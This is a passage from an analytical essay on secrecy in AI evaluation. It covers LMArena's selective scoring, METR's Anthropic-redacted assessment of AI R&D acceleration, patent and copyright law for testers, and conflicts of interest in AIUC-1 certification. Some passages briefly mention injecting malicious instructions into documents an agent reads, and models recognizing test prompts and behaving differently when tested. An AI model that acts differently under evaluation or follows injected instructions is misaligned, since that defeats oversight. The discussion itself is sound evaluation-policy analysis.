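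*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that, in the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, their scores would still have differed by chance, and the highest would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level. A company that publishes only its best score therefore has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even if their products are equally good. Real variants do differ, so choosing the best one is also ordinary product development. The bias comes from scoring the winner on the same votes that selected it, and LMArena could remove it by scoring the released model only on new votes.

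Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from Chatbot Arena helps a developer do well there. They trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of data and measured how often each won on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Hiding the test items would not have prevented this gain, because the new prompts visitors write every day resemble the old ones, and companies with more models on the site receive more of the prompts.

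In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned to improve the site after its discussions with them. However, it rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any provider was free to submit more variants. This response addresses the complaint about unequal treatment but not the statistical problem, because if every company submitted 27 variants and published the best, every published score would be too high.

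LMArena also gave developers more secrecy than their need for confidentiality justified. It could have kept the variants anonymous until release, then published either the number each developer had tested or every variant's score. Competitors would have learned little of use, and readers could have taken into account that developers chose which scores to publish.

### An assessment whose evidence the auditee redacted

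LMArena chose its own rules, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access may have no choice about what it withholds. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for most of the increase.

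For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. The report opens with a disclosure that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

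This reason passes the no-competitors test because it concerns Anthropic's competitors, not METR's. It justifies withholding the evidence and any reasoning that would reveal it, but METR can still publish its general procedure. It is less clear how long the reason will hold. Technical knowledge loses its commercial value as other companies catch up, perhaps within a year or two at the present pace, but nobody has announced when the redactions will end.

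METR had negotiated some protection for readers. It could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which is better than a report that only appears complete. They still can't tell whether METR drew the right conclusion from the evidence, and METR itself observed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

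METR has said that some of its most influential findings were redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this to imply that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) That is a natural reading, but influential evidence can also be ambiguous, and outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted findings were.

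Not every METR assessment has had this problem. For its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) had access to five passages that the public version left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR could describe every redaction that mattered. It could also publicly disagree with Anthropic, writing that the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

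The subject probably explains the difference. Evidence that a model might sabotage its developer is embarrassing but doesn't help competitors much, while evidence about what makes research faster nearly tells them how to do the same. If so, audited developers will be most secretive about how fast the most advanced AI is improving, which is where governments may most want detail.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's redacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He conceded that there was a case for withholding commercial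 material from publication, but argued that this did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee.

Byrne's distinction is sound. Anthropic says it worries that other developers will learn from the material. A committee is not a developer, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose redacted reports for the public and complete ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A second auditor with the same access could also repeat the work, a check known as re-performance. Anthropic has begun to widen access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The announcement does not make clear whether any of these evaluators may check another's conclusions.

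Even with private checking, outsiders would have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards under those conditions. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, before the Anthropic assessment appeared. People accept a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the client's files partly because accounting rules are public and settled, but there are no settled methods for deciding whether an AI company is losing control of its models. If the evidence is also secret, other researchers cannot learn from the case or propose better ways to weigh such evidence.

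### The evaluator's income

The fourth reason is to stop competitors from copying a method, and it can cover any part they could copy, including scoring rules, software and accumulated results. It lasts until competitors develop something equally good, and trade secret law sets no time limit. Unlike the other reasons, it mostly disappears when there are no competitors. Even a monopolist, however, might want to conceal how its test works from a client that could learn the method and run the test itself.

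Nonprofits can also have some commercial motive for secrecy. ARC Prize's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) forbid visitors to use its website to compete with it or, without permission, to exploit the content commercially. Many websites have similar terms, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software, so the terms are only weak evidence that it wants to keep other testers out. They do show that an organization whose mission is to promote open research can still use ordinary business contracts.

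In practice these reasons overlap, and the easiest way to separate them is to look at who is excluded. The risk of contamination justifies keeping test items from developers and the public, but it is a weaker reason to refuse another tester that has good security and has agreed not to share them. Suppose a firm certifies customer-service chatbots and hides both its attack prompts and its grading formula. The prompts would lose their value if developers trained on them. If the formula only counts successful attacks and weights them by harm, a developer can improve its grade only by making the chatbot safer, so the firm would have to justify hiding the formula on commercial grounds.

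## How an evaluation firm profits from secrecy, publication or being first

A testing firm that hides its grading formula to protect its income may have few other ways to own it. Copyright covers the words and code that express a method, but not the method itself. A patent can cover the method, but the firm must publish the method to get one, and American courts reject many patents on such methods.

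### What copyright leaves out

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden*, from 1880. Charles Selden had copyrighted a book explaining a bookkeeping system that fitted a day's, week's or month's accounts on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that did much the same with different columns and headings. Selden's side argued that this infringed the copyright, because nobody could use the system without ruling similar lines. The Court held that copyright stopped others from reprinting Selden's explanation, but not from using the system and ruling the lines it needed. Only a patent could have given him exclusive rights to the system, and the patent office would first have examined whether it was new. The Court wrote that granting the same right without that examination would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public."

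An AI testing firm is in Selden's position. A competitor may follow the procedure in the firm's published manual and apply its scoring rule, but may not reprint the manual or copy the software. Copyright probably also covers the wording of longer test items, though a competitor can write its own items on the same plan.

### Patents on tests and software

A patent holder can stop competitors from using a method even if they invented it independently, usually for 20 years from the application. But American courts do not allow patents on laws of nature or abstract ideas, because a monopoly over such basic tools might hold back more innovation than it encourages.

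*Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus Laboratories* (2012) began as a dispute between a testing company and its customer. Prometheus sold a blood test that helped doctors adjust the dose of certain drugs for autoimmune diseases. Its patent covered giving the drug and measuring a breakdown product in the blood. A level below about 230 units suggested that the dose was too low, and a level above about 400 suggested that it was too high. Mayo Clinic used the test until it announced in 2004 that it would sell its own, with an upper limit of 450. A lower court thought 450 was close enough to 400 to infringe the patent. But the Supreme Court ruled for Mayo, because the link between blood levels and harm was a law of nature and doctors already knew how to give the drug and take the measurement.

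The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. Alice had patented the use of a computer as a go-between in financial exchanges, to reduce the risk that only one side would pay. Under the Court's two-step test, a judge asks whether a patent is directed at an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept." The Court found that using a go-between was an old idea and that doing it on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

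Many AI tests send prompts to a model, compare the answers with a threshold and report the result. A patent on that general procedure would probably fail. A new technique for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards has a better chance, but it may still be hard to patent. The Court gave weight to inventions that improve how a computer works, and a test measures a model without improving it.

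The US patent office has recently become more willing to treat machine-learning inventions as eligible for patents. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) traces the change to *Ex parte Desjardins*, in which a review panel withdrew an eligibility rejection of a machine-learning application in September 2025. According to Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework*, the office added the decision to its examiners' manual that December, and its appeal board has since followed it. The *Desjardins* application concerned a better way of training a model, so the decision may not help evaluation firms much.

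Courts can still invalidate patents that the patent office grants. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, rejected patent claims on a method of calculating profitability, although a lower court had accepted them (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). Those denials leave the lower rulings in force but do not endorse them. A testing firm may therefore find a patent easier to obtain than to enforce.

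### What the existing patents cover

CalypsoAI, an AI security company, lists two patents on AI testing in a description of its business. *Artificial intelligence adversarial vulnerability audit tool* describes software that takes an image a model has classified, alters it step by step until the model classifies it differently, and reports the alterations. The other patent is about measuring a model's robustness. Patent Leaderboard's *Neil Serebryany*, a list of that inventor's patents, includes two further patents with the same titles, granted in 2022 and 2024.

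The image patent would be of little use against a competitor that tests chatbots with typed prompts. CalypsoAI would also have trouble detecting a competitor that altered images on its own computers.

Patent examiners have objected to several newer applications about language models. Prosecution Insights' *Dynamic Evaluation System for Responsible AI in Large Language Models* reports that by April 2026 the examiner had objected to a Microsoft application from June 2024 over eligibility, novelty, obviousness and the adequacy of the description. Intuit's application on automated evaluation met objections about eligibility and obviousness, according to Prosecution Insights' *End-to-End Automated Large Language Model Evaluation and Deployment*. Neither rejection was final. Bank of America received a final rejection for obviousness, according to Prosecution Insights' *Intelligent Steward Platform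 for Validation of Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs*. An applicant can still appeal or amend after a final rejection.

Three applications are too few to establish a success rate, and many applicants receive rejections before they obtain a patent. The office has also granted at least one patent on checking model outputs, *Dynamic input-sensitive validation of machine learning model outputs* (2024). But all three examiners objected that the claims were obvious, so looser eligibility rules alone would not have overcome the rejections. Obviousness may become a larger obstacle as more testers publish their methods, because examiners compare each application with what is already public.

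A large patent portfolio may reveal little about a firm's tests. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, had 25 granted patents by October 2025, according to Pearcy (2025), in *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation*. The company describes its patents as the foundation of its products, which include Automated Red Teaming, a tool that simulates attacks on AI systems. Yet it sorts the patents into 14 on protecting language models, five on model integrity, four on encryption and two on monitoring, with no category for testing. Some of them may still cover techniques the tool uses, but the total is not evidence that the tests are good, because patent examiners do not check whether a test predicts how a system will behave for its users.

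### Secrets, contracts and names

A trade secret requires no application or publication. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence, but others may discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. A developer that receives a tester's prompts may be able to reconstruct much of the method from them.

Contracts give a tester's prompts and methods some protection. A tester can require the developer to delete the prompts and not to train on them, and can require its own staff to keep the method confidential. These promises bind only the people who make them. If a prompt leaks and a stranger posts it online, the tester may have a claim against whoever leaked it but cannot make the prompt secret again.

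A regulator may also be entitled to see some of the material. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* notes that since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results for authorities that ask. The duty falls on the developer, so a contract with an outside tester has to let the developer comply.

A firm that publishes its test can still protect its name with a trademark. Competitors may run the test, but they may not present the results as the original firm's work. The firm can therefore give away the method and still charge for reports that carry its name, provided that clients value the name.

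### Why a firm might publish

The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to imitators. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, which Teece called complementary assets. EMI introduced the CT scanner but lost its lead to companies such as General Electric, which were better equipped to sell scanners to hospitals and maintain them.

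An AI tester's complementary assets include trained auditors, a trusted name and access agreements with developers. A firm that already has these assets can publish its method at modest risk, because a competitor that copies the method still lacks them. A startup whose only advantage is a clever test risks much more by publishing, because a large accounting firm could adopt the test and sell it to thousands of existing clients.

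*Profiting from Voluntary Information Spillovers* (2003), by Dietmar Harhoff, Joachim Henkel and Eric von Hippel, models companies that use an innovation instead of selling it. A user can reveal an improvement to a manufacturer, which may refine it and sell the better product to everyone, including the user's competitors. Revealing is therefore most attractive when competition between users is weak or when the user gains more from the refinements than its competitors do. A company that tests its own models can gain in this way by publishing its tools, since outsiders may fix bugs and add tests that it would otherwise have to pay for.

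In *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM Research invited users of its early open-source collection of attacks and defenses for AI models to report their experience and suggest improvements. ARC Prize got a more valuable response from OpenAI, which found a fault in ARC Prize's software, but ARC Prize then had to defend its official scores in public.

Letting staff publish can also lower a firm's salary costs. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered substantially less. AI evaluators may value publication just as highly, but they can also work for the developers, who pay far more than most testing firms.

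A firm may also publish a method defensively, because nobody else can then obtain a valid patent on it.

### When publishing pays

In a hypothetical example, a firm with a secret method carries out 20 audits a year and earns a margin (the fee less the direct cost of the work) of $200,000 on each, or $4 million in total. If the firm publishes the method, more clients hear of it and trust it, but competitors copy it and fees fall. The firm then carries out 35 audits a year at a margin of $130,000 each, for a total of $4.55 million, which is $550,000 more than it earned when the method was secret.

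Modest changes reverse the result:

| Assumption | Secret method | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.00 million | $4.55 million |
| Publication brings the total to only 30 audits | $4.00 million | $3.90 million |
| The margin falls to $110,000 after publication | $4.00 million | $3.85 million |
| The firm has staff for only 28 audits | $4.00 million | $3.64 million |
| Maintaining the public version costs $600,000 a year | $4.00 million | $3.95 million |
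| Competitors match the secret method anyway, cutting its margin to $150,000 | $3.00 million | $4.55 million |

At the lower margin, the firm needs 31 audits to do better than it did with the secret, so it can miss its target of 35 by at most four. The staffing limit may be the most likely problem, because going from 20 audits to 35 takes 75% more work and skilled judgment is expensive. The last row favors publication because secrets do not last. A firm that expects competitors to catch up within a year gives up little by publishing now, and it may gain a reputation as the originator.

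Publication can also become less profitable than secrecy over time. Suppose the firm earns $4.55 million in the first year, but once competitors have learned the method it does 30 audits a year at a margin of $120,000 each, or $3.6 million a year. Over three years it earns $11.75 million, slightly less than the $12 million it would have earned if the method had stayed secret.

The firm's calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone else. In the row where it has only enough staff for 28 audits, it loses $360,000 a year by publishing. If publication saved ten competitors $100,000 each by sparing them from developing a similar method, it would still be worthwhile overall, but the firm would have no reason to publish.

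### Who publishes and who sells closed tests

The best-known publishers do not depend on audit fees. The UK AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded, released Inspect, free software for building and running tests, in 2024. Inspect has separate components for the test items, the way the model attempts them and the scoring, so a tester can replace one and keep the others. Outside developers have added many ready-made tests.

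METR published Vivaria, its own software for running tests, and later began moving to Inspect. A company that sold such software would have given up a product, but METR saved maintenance work and made its tests easier for others to run.

METR has also published the method behind its best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR gives a model tasks that people have already timed, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs, and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Others can criticize the choice of curve or reanalyze the results, but they cannot fully repeat the test because METR keeps many of the tasks private. Publishing the method gains METR influence, which helps it attract donors and staff.

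Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test, following a researcher's instructions, and another to score the transcripts. Anthropic sells AI models rather than audits, so it loses no audit fees when a competitor uses Petri, and it stands to gain if other developers adopt its view of which behaviors matter. In the first published comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer that ranks its own product first has a conflict of interest, but because Petri is public, skeptics can change the instructions or the scoring model and see whether the ranking holds.

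The chipmaker NVIDIA likewise gives away garak, a toolkit that tests language models against more than 120 categories of vulnerability. For decisions about releasing its own models, NVIDIA also relies on people who look for new weaknesses by hand. It can publish the automated tests without giving away those people's skill.

Companies that sell testing tend to disclose less. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence, whose AI Validation product tests models against hundreds of attack techniques. Cisco's page on AI Defense advertises "algorithmically generated tests" that find a model's vulnerabilities and recommend guardrails, which are filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Cisco also sells guardrails, so it has a reason to find problems, and customers who cannot inspect the tests have difficulty telling whether a recommended guardrail is necessary. HiddenLayer has the same conflict of interest,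 since it sells both simulated attacks and protection against them.

Sellers of private tests can argue that models are less likely to recognize their prompts. Kili Technology, which sells data for testing and training AI, argues that models recognize well-known public collections of attack prompts and behave differently in response. If so, a model could look safer in a public test than it is in use. But a model might also recognize private prompts if they look artificial, so a buyer should ask for evidence that a private set avoids this problem. One check is to rewrite the prompts to resemble ordinary requests and see whether the model's behavior changes.

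Scale AI publishes evaluation methods and also sells evaluation work. Slack, Wang and colleagues at the company published a general approach to testing language models that combines human experts with AI assistance. Scale AI's *SEAL* announced a research lab that would work with standards bodies and also develop "comprehensive evaluation products." Publishing the approach advertises the company's expertise, while customers still pay for the people and data needed to apply it. Teece's theory would predict this business model for a firm with a large workforce and an easily copied procedure.

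These cases are a small convenience sample. They show that publication suits organizations with another source of income, but not that a firm that depends on audit fees would gain the 15 extra clients in the example.

### Being first in science

Scientists have long competed to publish first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that they fight bitterly over credit, despite being expected to be modest, because science rewards originality with recognition. He saw recognition as nearly all a scientist can own once a discovery is public. This reward encourages scientists to disclose their work, whereas a trade secret loses its value once disclosed.

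Merton described how some early scientists announced discoveries as anagrams to establish priority without telling their rivals what they had found. An AI tester can do the same by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file in such a way that it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. If the tester later releases its held-out test items, anyone can check that they haven't changed since the hash was published. But if testers received full credit for the hash alone, they would have less reason to release the items.

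There is good evidence from biology that racing can lower quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where scientists work out the structures of proteins and can measure objectively how well each structure fits the data. The most promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among groups that had less to gain from publishing first, which suggests that the race was partly responsible.

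AI evaluators probably face similar pressure to be first when a new model or risk appears. The first test will attract attention even if its items contain errors, and a team that spends another three months checking its own test may find that everyone already uses the first one. Errors do more harm than in biology if developers begin to optimize for the flawed test before anyone corrects it.

### Being first in marketing

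Testing and certification firms also compete to be first, but they can claim to be first without disclosing a method. In its announcement about the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, Schellman (2026) called itself the "first accredited auditor" in the headline and the "first authorized auditor" in the text. Accreditation and authorization are different achievements. An independent body had accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, but for AIUC-1 the announcement describes a partnership with the company behind the standard. That company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers audit evidence and reports on it.

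Certified companies make similar claims. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that it was the first AI platform "in the audit and advisory category" to meet AIUC-1. It described the certification as "conducted by Schellman," although Schellman says the standard's owner issues the certificate. In November 2026 BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Both claims may be true, but almost any company can be first if it defines its category narrowly enough.

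A company's claim to be the first to earn a certification can be informative. The first company to seek a new certification takes a risk that later ones avoid, and it may discover unclear requirements that the standard's owner can then fix. Customers also learn that the certification is available. But they can't tell from the date how strict the audit was, and an early certificate may be worth less than a later one if auditors were still learning to apply the standard.

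Competition to be first also encourages firms to reword a known set of attacks and announce it as a new test. Other researchers can point out the resemblance to earlier tests if the firm publishes its own. If the firm keeps the test secret, customers may pay twice for much the same information, or treat two similar results as independent confirmation.

A firm that expects to announce the first test of its kind also has reason to withhold partial results until the launch, and to say little afterwards about the method's faults, since customers who knew about them might choose a different test. The scientists Merton studied had the same temptation, but rivals could build a reputation by exposing their mistakes. When a firm keeps its test suite closed, its rivals have much less evidence they can use to find mistakes.

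## Turning one firm's method into an industry standard

A testing firm that is first to market can try to keep its lead by making its criteria the industry standard. A new firm usually has to give its criteria away because it lacks the trust that lets ISO charge for its documents. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, is trying to make its own criteria, AIUC-1, the industry standard. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as issuing a refund, with little human supervision.

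### What the owner can sell

The owner of a free standard makes its money by selling what people need to use it. Auditors need accreditation and training, and companies need tests and a certificate. The owner can withhold these from anyone who does not pay, and demand for them grows as more companies adopt the standard.

AIUC's co-founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described their business in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. The companies that AIUC certifies pay an annual fee. Kvist called the interviewer's guess of five to six figures "broadly correct" and said the price depends on how much there is to test.

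The owner also decides when the criteria change. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group for voice agents. If a rival tester needs a month after each revision to rewrite its tests and retrain its staff, it will be out of date for four months of every year, while the owner can prepare before announcing the change. This can happen even if the revisions are justified.

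Switching costs also protect the owner. A developer seeking certification has to collect policies, technical records and test results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* reports that AIUC gives typical times of four to eight weeks in one place and five to ten in another. A bank may also have written the standard into its purchasing rules. Suppose a better standard would save each of 50 developers $30,000 a year, but a developer that switched alone would lose $100,000 in sales to buyers who did not recognize it. None would switch, although they would save a total of $1.5 million a year if they all did.

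### Adoption by the market, by a committee or by law

A standard adopted through market use has only as much authority as buyers give it, and its owner can change it without a vote. A formal body such as ISO writes standards through committees of national delegates, so no single company controls the text, but agreement takes longer. If a law requires a standard, companies must use it even if they dislike it, and a private owner could charge them more as a result.

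Some standards fall between these types. SOC 2, a framework for reporting on how service companies protect data, comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It spread mainly because large customers asked for it. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2 when AIUC launched in July 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

AIUC-1 is also voluntary, but insurance could make it hard to refuse. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If ordinary policies exclude these losses and specialized AI policies require a certificate, a company may need the certificate to do business. That is still some way off. Insurance Thought Leadership's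 *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes total premiums for dedicated AI liability insurance as "immaterial."

### Who does what in AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, which has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Kvist said the company met more than 500 people while preparing it, including security leaders and lawyers at the enterprises that buy agents. A consortium of security leaders also advises on it. Schellman said the consortium had more than 60 members, and Sensiba, another audit firm, later said it had more than 250.

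Some of the advice comes from companies that AIUC certifies. Dattani said these companies report which new safeguards work well for them, and that AIUC incorporates what it learns. The companies are well placed to know, but they also benefit if the standard requires what they already do. Kvist said most topics caused little disagreement, partly because many requirements concern disclosure and leave the buyer to decide how much risk is acceptable. AIUC made its own judgment on the more controversial question of harms to society, such as whether a product could help people carry out cyberattacks.

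A developer seeking certification first chooses which agent to submit. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent." The developer can therefore also choose which tools and data the audit covers, and the certificate may apply to a narrower product than the one a customer buys.

AIUC's own team then compares the agent with the standard and helps the developer fix what is missing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1. AIUC's founders said their smallest customer, which had two or three employees, got hands-on help putting safeguards in place.

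An outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report. According to Sensiba, the auditor must review the code, settings and logs of the agent as it actually runs. The developer chooses the auditor from firms that AIUC deems eligible. To earn full accreditation, a firm must complete a witness audit, in which an assessor watches it work. A consultancy's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, showed one accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba has since named five firms that already audit against AIUC-1, including BDO and Grant Thornton, and has joined them with provisional accreditation.

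Accounts differ on who runs the technical tests. Zeltser writes that AIUC does, and Schellman and AIUC's founders say the same. Mindgard says the accredited auditor does. The first account is more credible because it comes from the people doing the work, although the arrangement may vary as more auditors join.

In the tests, AIUC tries to make the agent fail, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a document it reads. Mindgard reports a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, many of which are versions of the same attack. Not every agent faces all of them. KPMG (2026) announced that its aIQ Capture platform had undergone more than 900 tests. A buyer can learn little from either number unless the attacks suit what the agent can do, because a voice agent and a coding agent have different weaknesses.

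AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year and requires new technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements, while Mindgard states that the safety area requires adversarial testing. These statements may apply to different safety requirements, so a buyer needs to know which ones AIUC tested.

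### How much of AIUC-1 is open

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, calls AIUC-1 an open-source standard. Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, also calls it "open source as a standard" in a comment that Mindgard quotes. Neither names a license. In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, change and redistribute the work, but people often apply the phrase to any document that is free to read. A rival would need to know which meaning applies before publishing an improved AIUC-1.

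Kim's phrase covers the standard, but it is unclear whether it also covers the attack scenarios. Mindgard names categories of attack, such as attempts to extract data, but another firm could not repeat a test knowing only the category and a total. The risk of contamination would justify hiding the exact prompts from developers, but it would hardly justify hiding them from accredited auditors who had promised confidentiality.

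The ability to run the test scenarios matters more commercially than access to the requirements. If only AIUC can run the scenarios, other firms may apply the requirements for free but cannot offer an equivalent certificate. Every company that adopts the requirements then becomes a possible customer for AIUC's testing.

### The AICPA offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering for AI systems and agents. It combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 frameworks, according to the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

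The partnership could help AIUC sell AIUC-1 to many of the companies that build AI agents without a large sales force, because accounting firms already sell those companies SOC 2 reports. The AICPA gets a product for a fast-growing technology without writing technical criteria from scratch.

The AICPA and AIUC change their criteria in different ways. On October 28, ten days after AICPA & CIMA announced the offering, its *Audit & Assurance* page listed a proposed update to the SOC 2 criteria, and the AICPA is taking comments on it until mid-January. AIUC consults its advisers and revises AIUC-1 every quarter. AIUC-1 would become more like a professional standard if the AICPA gained a say over those revisions. Otherwise, accountants would be selling a product whose requirements one startup could change on its own.

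### The conflict-of-interest argument

Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of credit rating agencies, which earn their fees from the companies they rate. He also cites Zack Korman, a security researcher who has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Their criticism depends on four premises:

1. AIUC earns more when more agents pass. Certified companies pay its yearly fees, and they are also the likely customers for its insurance.
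2. AIUC controls most of what decides whether an agent passes. It writes the requirements, runs the tests and issues the certificate. The auditors who supply the remaining evidence need AIUC's accreditation and hope that the developer will hire them again.
3. Buyers cannot easily detect leniency. They see a report, but a weakness may cause no visible harm for years.
4. No outside body has the authority to correct AIUC. Zeltser points out that calling AIUC-1 a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, since AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

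The second and fourth premises are documented. The first is true in the short run, though a certifier with a reputation for passing everyone would eventually lose customers. Together the premises show that AIUC has a motive and an opportunity to be lenient, but not that it has been lenient.

AIUC's help with repairs adds to the problem. According to the AWS listing, impartiality rules forbid auditors from providing preparatory services. AIUC has more influence over the outcome than any auditor, yet it helps developers prepare their agents and then tests them. If an agent still fails, the failure reflects partly on AIUC's own advice.

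As evidence that the tests find real faults, Kvist said that certain attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round and that the failure rate often falls by 90% after repairs, which would bring 25% down to 2.5%. But a developer that has just repaired its agent with the tester's help may have learned to stop only that tester's attacks. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this worry, citing research in which human attackers got past every defense they faced. Kvist answered that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter and that the market decides how much testing is enough. A second team could provide a better check by attacking a sample of certified agents with scenarios that AIUC had not seen.

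### Whether the insurance disciplines the certifier

Labenz, who had invested in AIUC, also asked how it would avoid what happened to the rating agencies. Kvist replied that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game," whereas Moody's had no direct financial stake in the accuracy of its ratings. If AIUC certified unsafe agents, it would lose money on the resulting claims.

How much claims would cost AIUC depends on its contract with the insurer. AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on an insurer's behalf. Mindgard explains that a licensed insurer, such as AIUC's partner Beazley, issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and possibly a further payment if claims are low. Before the first policy went on sale, Dattani said that AIUC's pay would depend on the insurer's profit from the policies, so AIUC would receive much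 less or nothing after large losses.

AIUC can therefore lose income it hoped to earn, but the insurer pays the claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC collects $100,000 for certifying a doubtful agent and $30,000 in commission on its insurance. AIUC also expects a $200,000 bonus if the year's claims are low. The agent has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million loss, which would cancel the bonus.

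AIUC earns $130,000 by certifying the agent and has a 5% chance of losing its $200,000 bonus to a large claim, an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer's expected claims from the same agent are $250,000. AIUC would profit from leniency unless a large claim cost it at least $2.6 million, 13 times the bonus. Putting all of AIUC's commissions at risk would narrow the gap, but AIUC would also have to repay money from earlier years or post some of its own capital to come close to sharing the loss.

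Most of the discipline would have to come from the insurers that work with AIUC. Kvist also said in his answer that after heavy losses they would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. An insurer is a better watchdog than thousands of scattered bondholders because it sees every claim on its policies and can end the contract. But AIUC would still be risking its reputation and future business, and rating agencies had reputations to lose too.

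The insurer would also struggle to notice leniency early. Dattani said that insurers can feed the results of AIUC's attacks directly into their pricing models, so they set their prices partly on evidence from the firm they would need to monitor. Joerg Proeve, the insurance consultant who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, argues that evaluation data is not independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. He has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate a reliable link between AI test results and the frequency and cost of losses. Without that link, the first clear sign that a certificate was too lenient would be a run of claims.

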